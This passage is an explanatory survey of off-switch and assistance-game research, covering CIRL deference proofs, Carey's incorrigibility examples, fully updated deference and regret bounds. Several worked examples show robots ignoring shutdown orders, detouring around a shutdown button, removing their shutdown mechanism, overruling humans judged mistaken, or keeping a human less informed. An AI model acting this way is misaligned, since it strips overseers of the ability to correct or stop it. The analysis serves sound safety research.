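Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth. On average, deferring then gains 18 × (1 − e) and loses 8 × e, so it is worth 18 − 26e. Booking without asking is worth 10, so the robot does that when e is above 8/26, or about 31%.

In general, let G be the average gain over all cases, counting bad cases as zero, and let L be the average loss over all cases, counting good cases as zero. A robot that expects the action to be good on balance stops deferring when e exceeds L/(L + G). Here G is 18 and L is 8.

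Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. With β = 10, Alice approves a hotel worth 2 to her 55% of the time and one worth 20 about 88% of the time. Over the range from −40 to 60, she is wrong in about 14% of cases, but mostly about hotels that hardly matter to her. Deferring is worth about 16.5, compared with about 14.4 if she were wrong 14% of the time whatever the stakes.

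For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a formula for the advantage of deferring:

advantage = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The approval curve gives the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A correction happens when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her approval depends on U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she decides by tossing a coin, the curve's slope is zero, and with a mean of 10 the advantage is −10 × ½ = −5.

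### Which mistakes matter?

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's belief is normally distributed and reduces the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and the human's probability of answering correctly in each case. The paper treats a human who answers wrongly as a rational player with the opposite utility function, so that standard game theory applies.

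In the hotel example, let r⁺ be the probability that Alice approves a hotel she would like, and r⁻ the probability that she rejects one she would dislike. Deferring is worth 18r⁺ − 8(1 − r⁻). (The theorem as printed has r⁻ in the last term instead of 1 − r⁻, but its proof has the correct term.) Deferring beats booking at once when 8r⁻ > 18(1 − r⁺), that is, when the expected loss Alice prevents by rejecting bad hotels exceeds the expected value she gives up by rejecting good ones.

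A robot that expects its action to be good therefore has more reason to bypass a human who is too cautious than one who is too agreeable. If Alice never approves a bad hotel but rejects more than 44% of the good ones, the robot stops asking her. If she approves every good hotel and almost every bad one, the robot still asks, because her rare vetoes only block bad hotels.

The five numbers are enough only if Alice's errors don't depend on how good or bad the hotel is, beyond whether she would like it, although Wängberg and colleagues present the result as covering any pattern of human error. For the noisy Alice with β = 10, the formula gives about 14.6 instead of the true value of about 16.5 because it doesn't account for how rarely she gets the important cases wrong.

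### Costly questions and longer games

The theorem assumes that questions take none of Alice's time or attention. If we subtract c for each question, deferring is worth 18 − c, so the robot books without asking once c is above 8. For the confident robot whose belief runs from −10 to 90, this limit is only 0.5. If Alice is wrong 10% of the time, the limit in the original example falls from 8 to 5.4.

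Some of this is desirable, because a household robot that asked permission before opening each cupboard would be useless. A robot that acts without asking might still stop if told to, but the one-round game cannot represent this.

A longer game creates a different problem, because "don't do that" and "switch off" have the same effect only in a single round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions. Action A is worth −1 each time, and the robot thinks action B is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to switch off. If the robot takes this as a judgement on A alone, it can stay on and propose B in the next round. There is a 50% chance that she approves, and B then earns 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. Staying on has an expected value of 49.5 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot gives up A but ignores the order to switch off.

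We can fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait". She can then reject A without ending the game. If she is rational and knows what else the robot could do, she orders a shutdown only when nothing else is worth doing. A shutdown order is then evidence about B as well as A, so the robot has no reason to ignore it.

But longer games also make the other assumptions harder to satisfy. A plan for 100 rounds is harder to judge than a single action, so the human will probably make more mistakes. She could approve one small step at a time instead, but then she would bear the burden of answering 100 questions.

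Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note as a limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide. Suppose Alice is wrong 10% of the time, but the robot would be wrong only 5% of the time if it followed her old hotel reviews. Deferring is then worth 15.4 and following the reviews 16.7, so the robot has a reason to stop Alice if she might switch it off before it has read them.

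### Four conditions for shutting down when needed

In the off-switch game, the robot cannot influence the human's answer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a more general problem, in which an AI system first acts, a person may then ask it to shut down, and the system decides whether to comply. They distinguish two goals:

- A *shutdown-aligned* system shuts down whenever the person, given what she has observed, would be better off if it did.
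- A *shutdown-instructable* system obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the person makes one whenever she would be better off, and keeps the expected value of shutdown from falling below zero. Without this last requirement, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

A chatbot could meet the first goal but not the second. Suppose it manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she wanted, and does the opposite of what she said. This chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but if her values changed so that she only wanted it to obey her, its policy would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown.

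CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, and Carey and Everitt proved that it succeeds under four conditions:

1. When the robot decides whether to comply, it knows the person's values.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. Apart from her own values, the person has observed nothing that the robot has not.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The hotel assistant defers to a rational Alice even though her yes or no never reveals exactly what the hotel is worth to her.

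Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which a shutdown-aligned system must be shutdown-instructable in the weaker sense that it obeys the requests it actually receives. One condition is that the system remains uncertain whether the person would be better off if it shut down. This condition is hard to combine with the list above, because a robot that knows the person's values and everything she has observed can work out whether she would be better off. CIRL therefore leads to obedience only in a narrow range of cases. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

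### A robot that knows something the human does not

The original theorem assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. In its version, the state of the world determines the action's value, and each player observes only part of that state. As in the original game, both players are rational and share the same payoff, asking carries no penalty, and there is only one round.

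In one example, a human wants to delete files with an assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works properly with only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her computer | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
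|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing from the question. She says no on version 1.0 because running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0 because it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human then says no on version 1.0, which prevents the crash, and yes on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the longer version of the paper, states that this is the only optimal pair of policies. An assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human therefore sometimes acts without asking her.

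Asking is useful here partly because it gives the human information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern, which wouldn't be possible if the assistant always asked.

The original theorem still holds as a special case. Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything useful that the robot knows, some optimal policy pair has the robot always defer, even if the human doesn't know the full state of the world. If instead the robot knows everything useful that the human knows, some optimal policy pair has the robot never defer.

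### Better information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of her version number. The assistant's best policy is then to ask about both types of code. She approves only on version 2, so the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

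Suppose the human can now see the whole version number. If the assistant still asks every time, she approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the average payoff is 7/6. But if the assistant runs code A without asking, she knows that any question is about code B and can always answer correctly. Code A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and code B contributes 3 + 3 = 6, for an average of 8/6. Giving the human more information therefore leaves her better off but makes the assistant defer to her less.

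Garber and colleagues also proved that making the robot *less* informed can reduce deference. Giving either player better information, however, never lowers the expected payoff under optimal play.

An obvious remedy is to let the robot tell the human what it knows. If it can send enough different messages to describe everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But a limited set of messages can backfire, as in a made-up example with five versions and three types of code, all equally likely.

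| Her computer | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Version 2 | 2 | −5 | 5 |
| Version 3 | 2 | 5 | −5 |
| Version 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 5 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

- With no messages, the assistant does best by always asking. The human approves on versions 1, 2 and 3, and the payoffs in the approved cases add up to 34. If the assistant ran X without asking, the total would be 33.
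- With two possible messages, it does best by using them to tell Y from Z, and by running X without asking. The total is 43. Asking about X as well would mean sharing a message with Y or Z, which lowers the total to 42.
- With three messages, it can name the code every time. It goes back to always asking, and the total is 44.

The proof in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that, for any number of messages, there is a game in which one extra message lowers the robot's probability of deferring from 1 to as close to 0 as we like.

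In all these cases, the players' information limits which sets of states they can pick out for taking the action. Better information or more messages give them more sets to choose from, and the best one may require the robot to ask more often or less often.

The effect also occurs with a human who goes only by her own observations and ignores the fact that the robot asked, a case Garber and colleagues also considered. In the example with codes A and B, she gives the same answers as before, so the robot still runs A without asking. With such a human, better information can lower the payoff, which may give the robot a reason to keep her less informed.

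The robot's policy in these examples maximizes the human's expected payoff by definition, so bypassing her is not obviously a fault. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, and that a designer who knows when robots avoid shutdown can decide how much payoff to give up for deference. They leave open whether such examples are common in practice.

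### Will the robot want to hear the answer?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a classical result about the value of information, which Neth credits to a 1967 proof by I. J. Good. According to this result, free information received before choosing among a fixed set of options never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always choose what it would have chosen without the information. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet either condition.

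Some agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, and people may want AI systems to share this caution. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the human is wrong 20% of the time. Deferring then yields 10 with probability 40%, 0 with probability 50% and −10 with probability 10%. The average is 3, so an expected utility maximiser defers. A cautious robot might start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of its probability. For this robot, deferring is worth −10 + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.4² = −0.3, which is less than the 0 it gets from switching itself off, so it switches itself off.

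If the human never made mistakes, deferring would be at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turned out to be. No sensible attitude to risk would then count against deferring, so the cautious robot would defer too.

A robot might also doubt its own updating, since exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical machine can malfunction. The robot that thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 expects 40 from booking at once. If it believes there is a 2% chance that it will mistake a yes for a no or vice versa, it expects only about 39.7 from hearing Alice's answer and acting on it. This doubt matters only if the robot acts on its own updated beliefs, a case that Neth distinguishes in a footnote from one in which Alice's answer takes effect automatically.

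Even a robot that updates perfectly may not defer if Alice's answer doesn't always reflect what she wants. The robot may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. By the earlier formula, the robot whose belief runs from −10 to 90 stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. If its belief ran from −1 to 99, the limit would be 0.01%. For any chance of error above zero, a robot that is confident enough will stop deferring.

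Good's theorem still holds in this case, because a robot that defers to Alice not only learns from her but also gives up the option of overruling her. With a 2% chance of error, a hotel that Alice has rejected is still worth about 2.8 to her on average, according to the robot's beliefs. If the robot can listen and then choose, it books the hotel anyway. Having to obey her lowers the value it expects, while listening alone does not.

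A robot arguably *should* overrule someone who is probably mistaken, and Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the robot starts with reasonable probabilities. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences exactly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

Neth sees a dilemma in trying to prove that AI systems will be safe, because strong guarantees need strong assumptions that may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions apply widely but prove little. He also argues that failures to defer may not be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. This argument is less secure because the limit varies so much. It was 31% in Russell's original hotel example, and only a poor assistant would misunderstand Alice that often.

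Whether the robot asks first depends mostly on how much harm it thinks it could do. Neth also uses Russell's example of a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that people would gain 45 on average from the plan, and a 10% chance that they would lose 200. It asks first unless the chance of a misleading answer is above 33%. If it thinks the possible loss is only 5, it stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer reaches 1.2%.

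## CIRL robots with a wrong model of the human

The off-switch theorem shows that a robot has a reason to defer to a rational human if the robot's model is right. The true reward must be among those the robot considers possible, and the robot must know how the human's orders depend on that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an agent overconfident about utilities will be hard to correct, and they left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

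Suppose a human wants a robot to stop and orders it to stop. The robot assumes that someone who wants it to stop gives this order with probability 0.99, and that anyone else gives it by mistake with probability 0.01. The table shows how the order changes the robot's beliefs if mistakes are independent.

| Prior probability that she wants it to stop | After one order | After two orders |
|---|---|---|
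| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.998 |

With a prior of 0.05, one order is enough, because 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 is much larger than 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. With a prior of 0, the robot treats every order as a mistake. The order is equally likely under all the remaining hypotheses, so it doesn't change their probabilities.

### A sign error in the reward function

A single programming error can put a robot in the first row of the table. Carey (2017) shows this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a series of small games based on the *supervision POMDP*, a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). At each step, the human, who knows θ, orders the robot to take an action. The robot treats the order only as evidence about θ, updates its beliefs, and takes the action it expects to be best, which may not be the one the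 human ordered.

Carey changes this model so that the robot's formula for calculating rewards from θ may differ from the human's, and so that the robot can take a shutdown action that ends the game in some states, called button states. The robot assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

In the first game, which has no button, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or start a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the plan is worth 2 or −50. A correctly programmed robot learns θ from the human's order and starts the plan only if θ is 0. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the plan is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it starts the plan whatever the human orders.

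The human cannot teach this robot anything by ordering the safe action, because the robot's formula treats that order as a mistake that is equally likely under either value of θ. The robot has the correct prior over θ, but it gives zero probability to the plan being worth −50.

The human loses 50 in the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95%, her average is −1.05.

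### Adding a shutdown button

Carey then adds a button state that the robot enters after starting the plan but before the plan has any effect. Shutting down in this state is worth 0 to the human. In every version after the first, he also hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, and the robot knows this.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Human's average payoff |
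|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Continues, because it thinks the plan is worth at least 2 | −1.05 at best |
| The robot must obey a shutdown order | Starts the plan, then shuts down | 0.9 with Carey's strategy |
| The robot can also take a detour around the button state | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best |
| As above, but the robot gets 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a correct robot | 0 |
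| The robot gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and the detour costs it 0.01 | Goes to the button state and shuts down | 0.9 with Carey's strategy |
| As above, but the detour earns it 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 at best |

The conference version, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), gives the robot's rewards in the last three rows.

In the second version, Carey's strategy for the human is to order the safe action and then order shutdown if the robot starts the plan anyway. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. The human could raise this to 1.45 by letting the plan go ahead whenever θ is 0.

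The detour defeats the hard-coded rule. The robot knows that people sometimes press buttons by mistake. If it expects the plan to yield 28 (the average of 2 and 54) and puts the chance of a mistaken press at 0.2%, going through the button state lowers the expected value by about 0.06. The detour avoids this loss and has no downside for the robot, so the robot takes it.

Giving the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down removes its reason to avoid the button, but then even a correct robot shuts itself down and does no work. The last two versions use a simple form of utility indifference, and the result depends on whether the detour lowers or raises the robot's reward by 0.01. Carey thinks a gain is as realistic as a loss, because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware. The detour can also represent the robot removing its own shutdown mechanism or building a successor without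 one.

A stricter form of indifference would give the robot exactly as much reward as it could get by avoiding shutdown. The robot would then have no preference between its options, so the theory would not determine what it does. The human could break the ties, but the robot would have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown. This defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

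### What the scenarios prove

These games show that a robot can learn from human orders in the way CIRL prescribes and still ignore a shutdown order, so CIRL does not guarantee that a robot will shut down when told to. They do not show that most CIRL robots resist shutdown. In Carey's games, nine robots in ten have the correct formula, and in the first version with a button these robots do what the human wants.

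Many errors would be harmless. If the programmers typed 2 − 25θ, the robot would value the plan at −23 when θ is 1 and still take the safe action. The negative averages also depend on how common the sign error is. If fewer than about 5.9% of robots had the error, the human could expect a positive payoff even without a working button, although each faulty robot would behave just as badly.

The theorem does not cover the faulty robots because it requires correct probabilities for the possible rewards. Carey points out that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause similar failures.

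A wrong model can also make disobedience more dangerous. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes other assumptions of the off-switch game, such as the number of rounds and the penalty for asking. Robots that disobey a shutdown order in these games typically wait for more information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected, whereas Carey's faulty robot does carry it out. One commenter on the post argues that the problems come from a wrong model of the human's behaviour or a wrong prior over her values, and that her irrationality causes few problems as long as the robot knows exactly how she is irrational.

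### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues studied a subtler error, in which the robot considers the wrong features. A feature is a measurable property of an action, such as the price of a hotel, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The human knows the weights, and the robot must infer them from her orders. To keep the analysis simple, they made each round independent of the others.

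They measured the robot's *obedience*, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, which is how much more reward the human gets on average than with a robot that follows every order.

With a correct model, the best robot acts on its average estimate of the weights. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot's autonomy advantage is never negative, and that it follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to follow only the human's optimal orders. A human who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from the robot, but it takes longer to learn what she wants.

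This changes if the robot's model lacks a feature she cares about. Suppose three hotels cost $50, $100 and $150, and the robot considers only price. It picks the $50 hotel if it thinks she prefers cheap hotels, and the $150 hotel if it thinks she prefers expensive ones. The $100 hotel is never the single best choice, whatever weight the robot gives to price. If she orders that one because it is the only hotel with a lift, the robot treats her order as a mistake and books another.

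Adding a feature for lifts solves the problem, because a large enough weight on lifts makes the $100 hotel the best. An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the front door, also gives the robot more ways to explain her orders, so it obeys more often at first. With enough orders, it learns that the colour doesn't matter.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten randomly drawn features. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra features obeyed more than a robot with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage still rose to its maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much better to include too many features than too few.

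This advice is sensible, but extra features help only if they capture what is missing. A designer who has never thought of lifts may add many other features and still leave the robot unable to understand the order. People who write a proxy by hand have the same problem with attributes they forget.

### Less prior, more obedience

How the robot estimates the weights also affects how often it obeys. A *maximum-likelihood* robot uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable and ignores any prior. It follows her first order if some set of weights would make that order the best choice and the designers cap the size of the weights high enough. Milli and colleagues proved that no robot that acts on a single estimate of the weights is more obedient to the first order. A robot with a prior may disobey because it started with a strong belief that she wanted something else.

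If the maximum-likelihood robot misjudges how noisy the human's orders are, it still acts the same way, because the error only rescales its estimated weights. But the same error can change what a robot with a prior does. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that a customer wants tea, and she orders coffee. If it assumes that orders are right 95% of the time, it raises the probability that she wants coffee to 83% and brings coffee. If it assumes that they are right only 70% of the time, it raises the probability to only 37% and brings tea. So the robot with a prior, which is best when its model is correct, can be a worse choice than the maximum-likelihood robot when the model might be wrong.

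Milli and colleagues also used the maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders to test for missing features. For an initial period, the robot follows every order and checks whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. If it would have rejected many of them, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. For example, if three of the first ten orders are for the middle-priced hotel, a robot that considers only price would have followed only seven of them as first orders, so it should not trust its own judgement. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of other robots.

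Carey shows that a robot can pass such a test with a badly wrong model. The test detects missing features, but not a robot that confuses two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot's model treats switching off and pausing for a minute as the same action, "stop". Its owner switches it off every evening. The robot predicts each time that she will choose "stop", is always correct, and concludes that its model is right. After the initial period, it carries out "stop" by pausing for a minute and then goes back to work.

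### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a CIRL robot that can learn the human's preferences without deferring to her may prefer to stay on, learn them and then act without her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the example of an AI system that considers three possible utility functions equally likely. It starts to optimise the first, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong and the other two are equally likely.

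Suppose that optimising the right function is worth 100 and optimising the wrong one is worth 0. A compromise is worth 50 under either function. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue their own values, which is worth 70. Finding out which function is right subtracts 5 from the total.

| Option | Expected value according to the AI |
|---|---|
| Optimise one of the two functions | 50 |
| Compromise between them | 50 |
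| Shut down | 70 |
| Stay on, learn which function is right and optimise it | 95 |

The AI resists shutdown because it has the last option. Without that option it would shut down, even though it is better at optimising than the humans are. This argument holds only if the AI can learn what people want while resisting them, and expects better results than they would achieve alone.

A designer probably could not prevent this by making the AI believe that it cannot learn which utility function is right. The AI defers to humans only if it expects them to pursue the right function, and in that case it can usually learn about that function by watching them. If nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the functions it still considers possible and behave as if it had a single fixed utility function.

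An AI that has learned everything it can is in the same position. If it can predict this, it has a reason to protect its future choices now. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI that is uncertain about its utility function will be only as corrigible as one that had the final function from the start. It would also resist changes to its prior, since a different prior could lead to a different final function. This is an informal argument rather than a theorem, and its conclusion depends on what the AI will eventually learn.

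### Would a better prior be enough?

If one of the two remaining functions is right, people get 95 rather than 70 when the AI resists. But if neither is right, the AI would still calculate that resisting is worth 95, even if the result would be a disaster.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed about this danger. In the post's example, an AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. He argued that an AI with a weak prior would narrow down the possibilities gradually, and would meanwhile act cautiously, observe more and ask permission.

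A broad prior can delay the problem for a long time. Suppose a plan is worth 100 to people if the AI has understood them, and −1,000 if it has not. Asking a question lowers the outcome's value by 1 and always gets a correct answer. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a misunderstanding is above 0.1%, because it then avoids an expected loss of more than 1. If the chance starts at 20% and each piece of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of ten, the AI still asks after two pieces (0.25%) but not after three (0.025%).

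As Yudkowsky pointed out, the AI will stop asking once it expects that more evidence would not be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. If it has a wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, more evidence may make it more confident without making it more accurate.

Russell also argued that a small error in the final utility function would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that is 0.1% different, he expects people to get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. His estimate is roughly right if the two functions are close in every state, but it can be badly wrong if they differ greatly in a few states, as with the spiked functions of Cross and colleagues.

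Yudkowsky's main reply is that a correct prior would not make the AI corrigible. Nobody would need to shut down an AI with a correct prior, but if people had made a mistake in the prior, they could not shut the AI down. Carey makes the same point about the off-switch theorem. People need a shutdown button for cases where every other precaution has failed, and a theorem that assumes a correct model does not cover those cases.

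Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. A broad prior makes this less likely, but knowing whether any prior is broad enough is hard. Carey argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain errors of their own.

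Hadfield-Menell was similarly cautious in an interview with Filan (2021), describing assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, partly because the inference methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty that truly advanced systems would need to track. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that both players know the prior, and acknowledges that this is unlikely in real applications. It leaves open whether designers could use what they know about people to choose priors that favour deference.

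### One small verified module

Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the robot's actions. Programmers could ideally verify its code rigorously, which they could not do for the robot's whole model of human values. He sets three requirements, which should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong:

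- The module can override whatever the robot is doing.
- The robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The robot has a small incentive to keep it.

Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but he does not construct one. MIRI, which supported his research, similarly argues that a system with a learned utility function needs additional safeguards.

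The first requirement looks the most achievable. A module that cuts the power directly would stop even the cleaning robot that confuses switching off with pausing, because the module would not use the robot's own list of actions. If 10% of robots had a faulty reward function and 1% of modules failed independently, one robot in 1,000 would be both faulty and impossible to stop.

But the failures may not be independent, because a faulty robot can have a reason to get around the module. In Carey's third game with a button, the hard-coded shutdown rule works perfectly, but the robot avoids the state where the rule applies. Verifying the module's code would not prevent this. The other two requirements concern the incentives of the whole robot, including the parts nobody has verified.

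A small bonus for keeping the module might help. In the last of Carey's games, a bonus of 0.02 would outweigh the 0.01 that the robot gains from the detour. That bonus would be too small if the robot gained 0.05 from the detour, so the designers would need to know roughly how much a robot could ever gain by avoiding shutdown. They would also have to protect the bonus from errors, since a misplaced minus sign would give the robot a reason to remove the module.

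Carey's requirements also do not explicitly cover a robot that leaves the module intact but persuades its operators not to send the command.

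## Limits on computation and communication in assistance games

The failures in the previous section all start from an error in the robot's model. Even when the model is correct, the human and the robot still have to find a good pair of policies, and the human has to convey what she wants. Recent theorems limit how good a pair any fast algorithm can find, and set a minimum on the number of bits needed to convey what the human wants.

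### A game with new preferences every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game with many rounds. At the start of each round, the human learns her preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not θ, then takes its own action. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward but not what its other actions would have earned.

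For example, suppose a hospital patient has two call buttons, and a robot can bring her one of three trays. Each day she wants one of ten items. The reward is 1 if the tray contains it and 0 if not. Tray A holds items 1 to 5, tray B holds items 6 to 10, and tray C holds items 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. If one button means A and the other means B, she always gets what she wants. If they assign the first button to C because it is the fullest tray, the best choice for the second is A or B, and she can get only eight of the ten items.

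A joint policy is a pair of fixed rules, one for choosing the human's action given θ and one for choosing the assistant's response to that action. *Assistance regret* is the total reward of the best joint policy, chosen with hindsight, minus the total the players earned. For α-approximate regret, the best policy's total is multiplied by α before the subtraction. If the best policy would have earned 1,000 over 1,000 days and the players earned 700, their ordinary regret is 300, but their regret at α = 0.65 is 650 − 700 = −50. An algorithm has vanishing average regret if its regret per round tends to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

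### Counting the policies

If there are N possible preferences, the human has H possible actions and the assistant has A, there are Hᴺ × Aᴴ joint policies. In the office example with ten possible values of θ, the human has 59,049 policies and the robot has 27 (one of three responses to each of her three actions), so there are about 1.6 million pairs. With twenty values, there are about 94 billion.

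We only need to search the assistant's policies, because once we know how the assistant will respond to each action, we can find the human's best action separately for each θ. But if both players have 20 actions, the assistant has 20²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁶, which is too many to check one by one.

A problem can have a large number of candidates and still be easy to solve. For example, a satnav quickly finds the shortest route between two addresses in a city, even though the number of possible routes is enormous. We need a proof to find out whether a similarly fast method exists here.

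### A fast algorithm that gets 63%

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found learning algorithms for the human and the assistant that reach a fairly good policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds. The algorithms have vanishing average regret at α = 1 − 1/e, which is about 63.2%.

The algorithm relies on diminishing returns. We can describe the robot's policy as a set of pairs, each matching a button with the tray it brings. For a given θ, the value of the set is the reward from its best pair, since the patient will press that button. Adding a pair helps less when the set already contains good ones. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and fast methods can approximately maximise them.

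The algorithm first allows mixed plans, in which a button can stand for, say, one third of tray A and two thirds of tray B. Good mixed plans are quick to find, and the best one scores at least as well as the best ordinary plan. The algorithm then turns the mixed plan into an ordinary plan by picking a tray for each button at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

The 63% comes from this last step. Suppose there are three buttons, and one third of each stands for a tray with tea on it. In the mixed plan, tea counts as fully available because the thirds add up to 1. But if we pick the three trays independently, the chance that none of them has tea is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so tea is available only about 70% of the time. With more buttons and smaller fractions, this figure falls towards 63.2% but never below it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues pick trays in a slightly different way, with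 the same guarantee.

So far, one planner has chosen both policies. To let the players learn separately, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner and follow her half of its plan, since only she has seen the past values of θ. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and updates these algorithms with the rewards it observes. This works if the human rarely changes her plan and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. To keep changes rare, the planner reuses the same random numbers in every round, so the trays change only if the mixed plan does.

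With this method, the bound on average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^¼, where T is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to about 1/√T, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. The human uses the code to announce a new plan. For example, with ten actions each and a million rounds, she plays a secret sequence of 12 actions that means "new plan" and then spells out the assistant's new policy in another 10. The chance that she ever plays the secret sequence by accident is at most one in a million. No algorithm can improve on 1/√T by more than logarithmic factors.

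These guarantees are informative only after many rounds. If the human and the assistant each have ten actions, the bound without a code exceeds the total possible reward for about the first 100 million rounds, and the bound with a code does so for about the first 10,000, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. A more basic limitation is that the human has to run a demanding algorithm herself. The assistant's part is much easier, since it only needs to know its own actions and observe the rewards.

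### Why no fast algorithm does better

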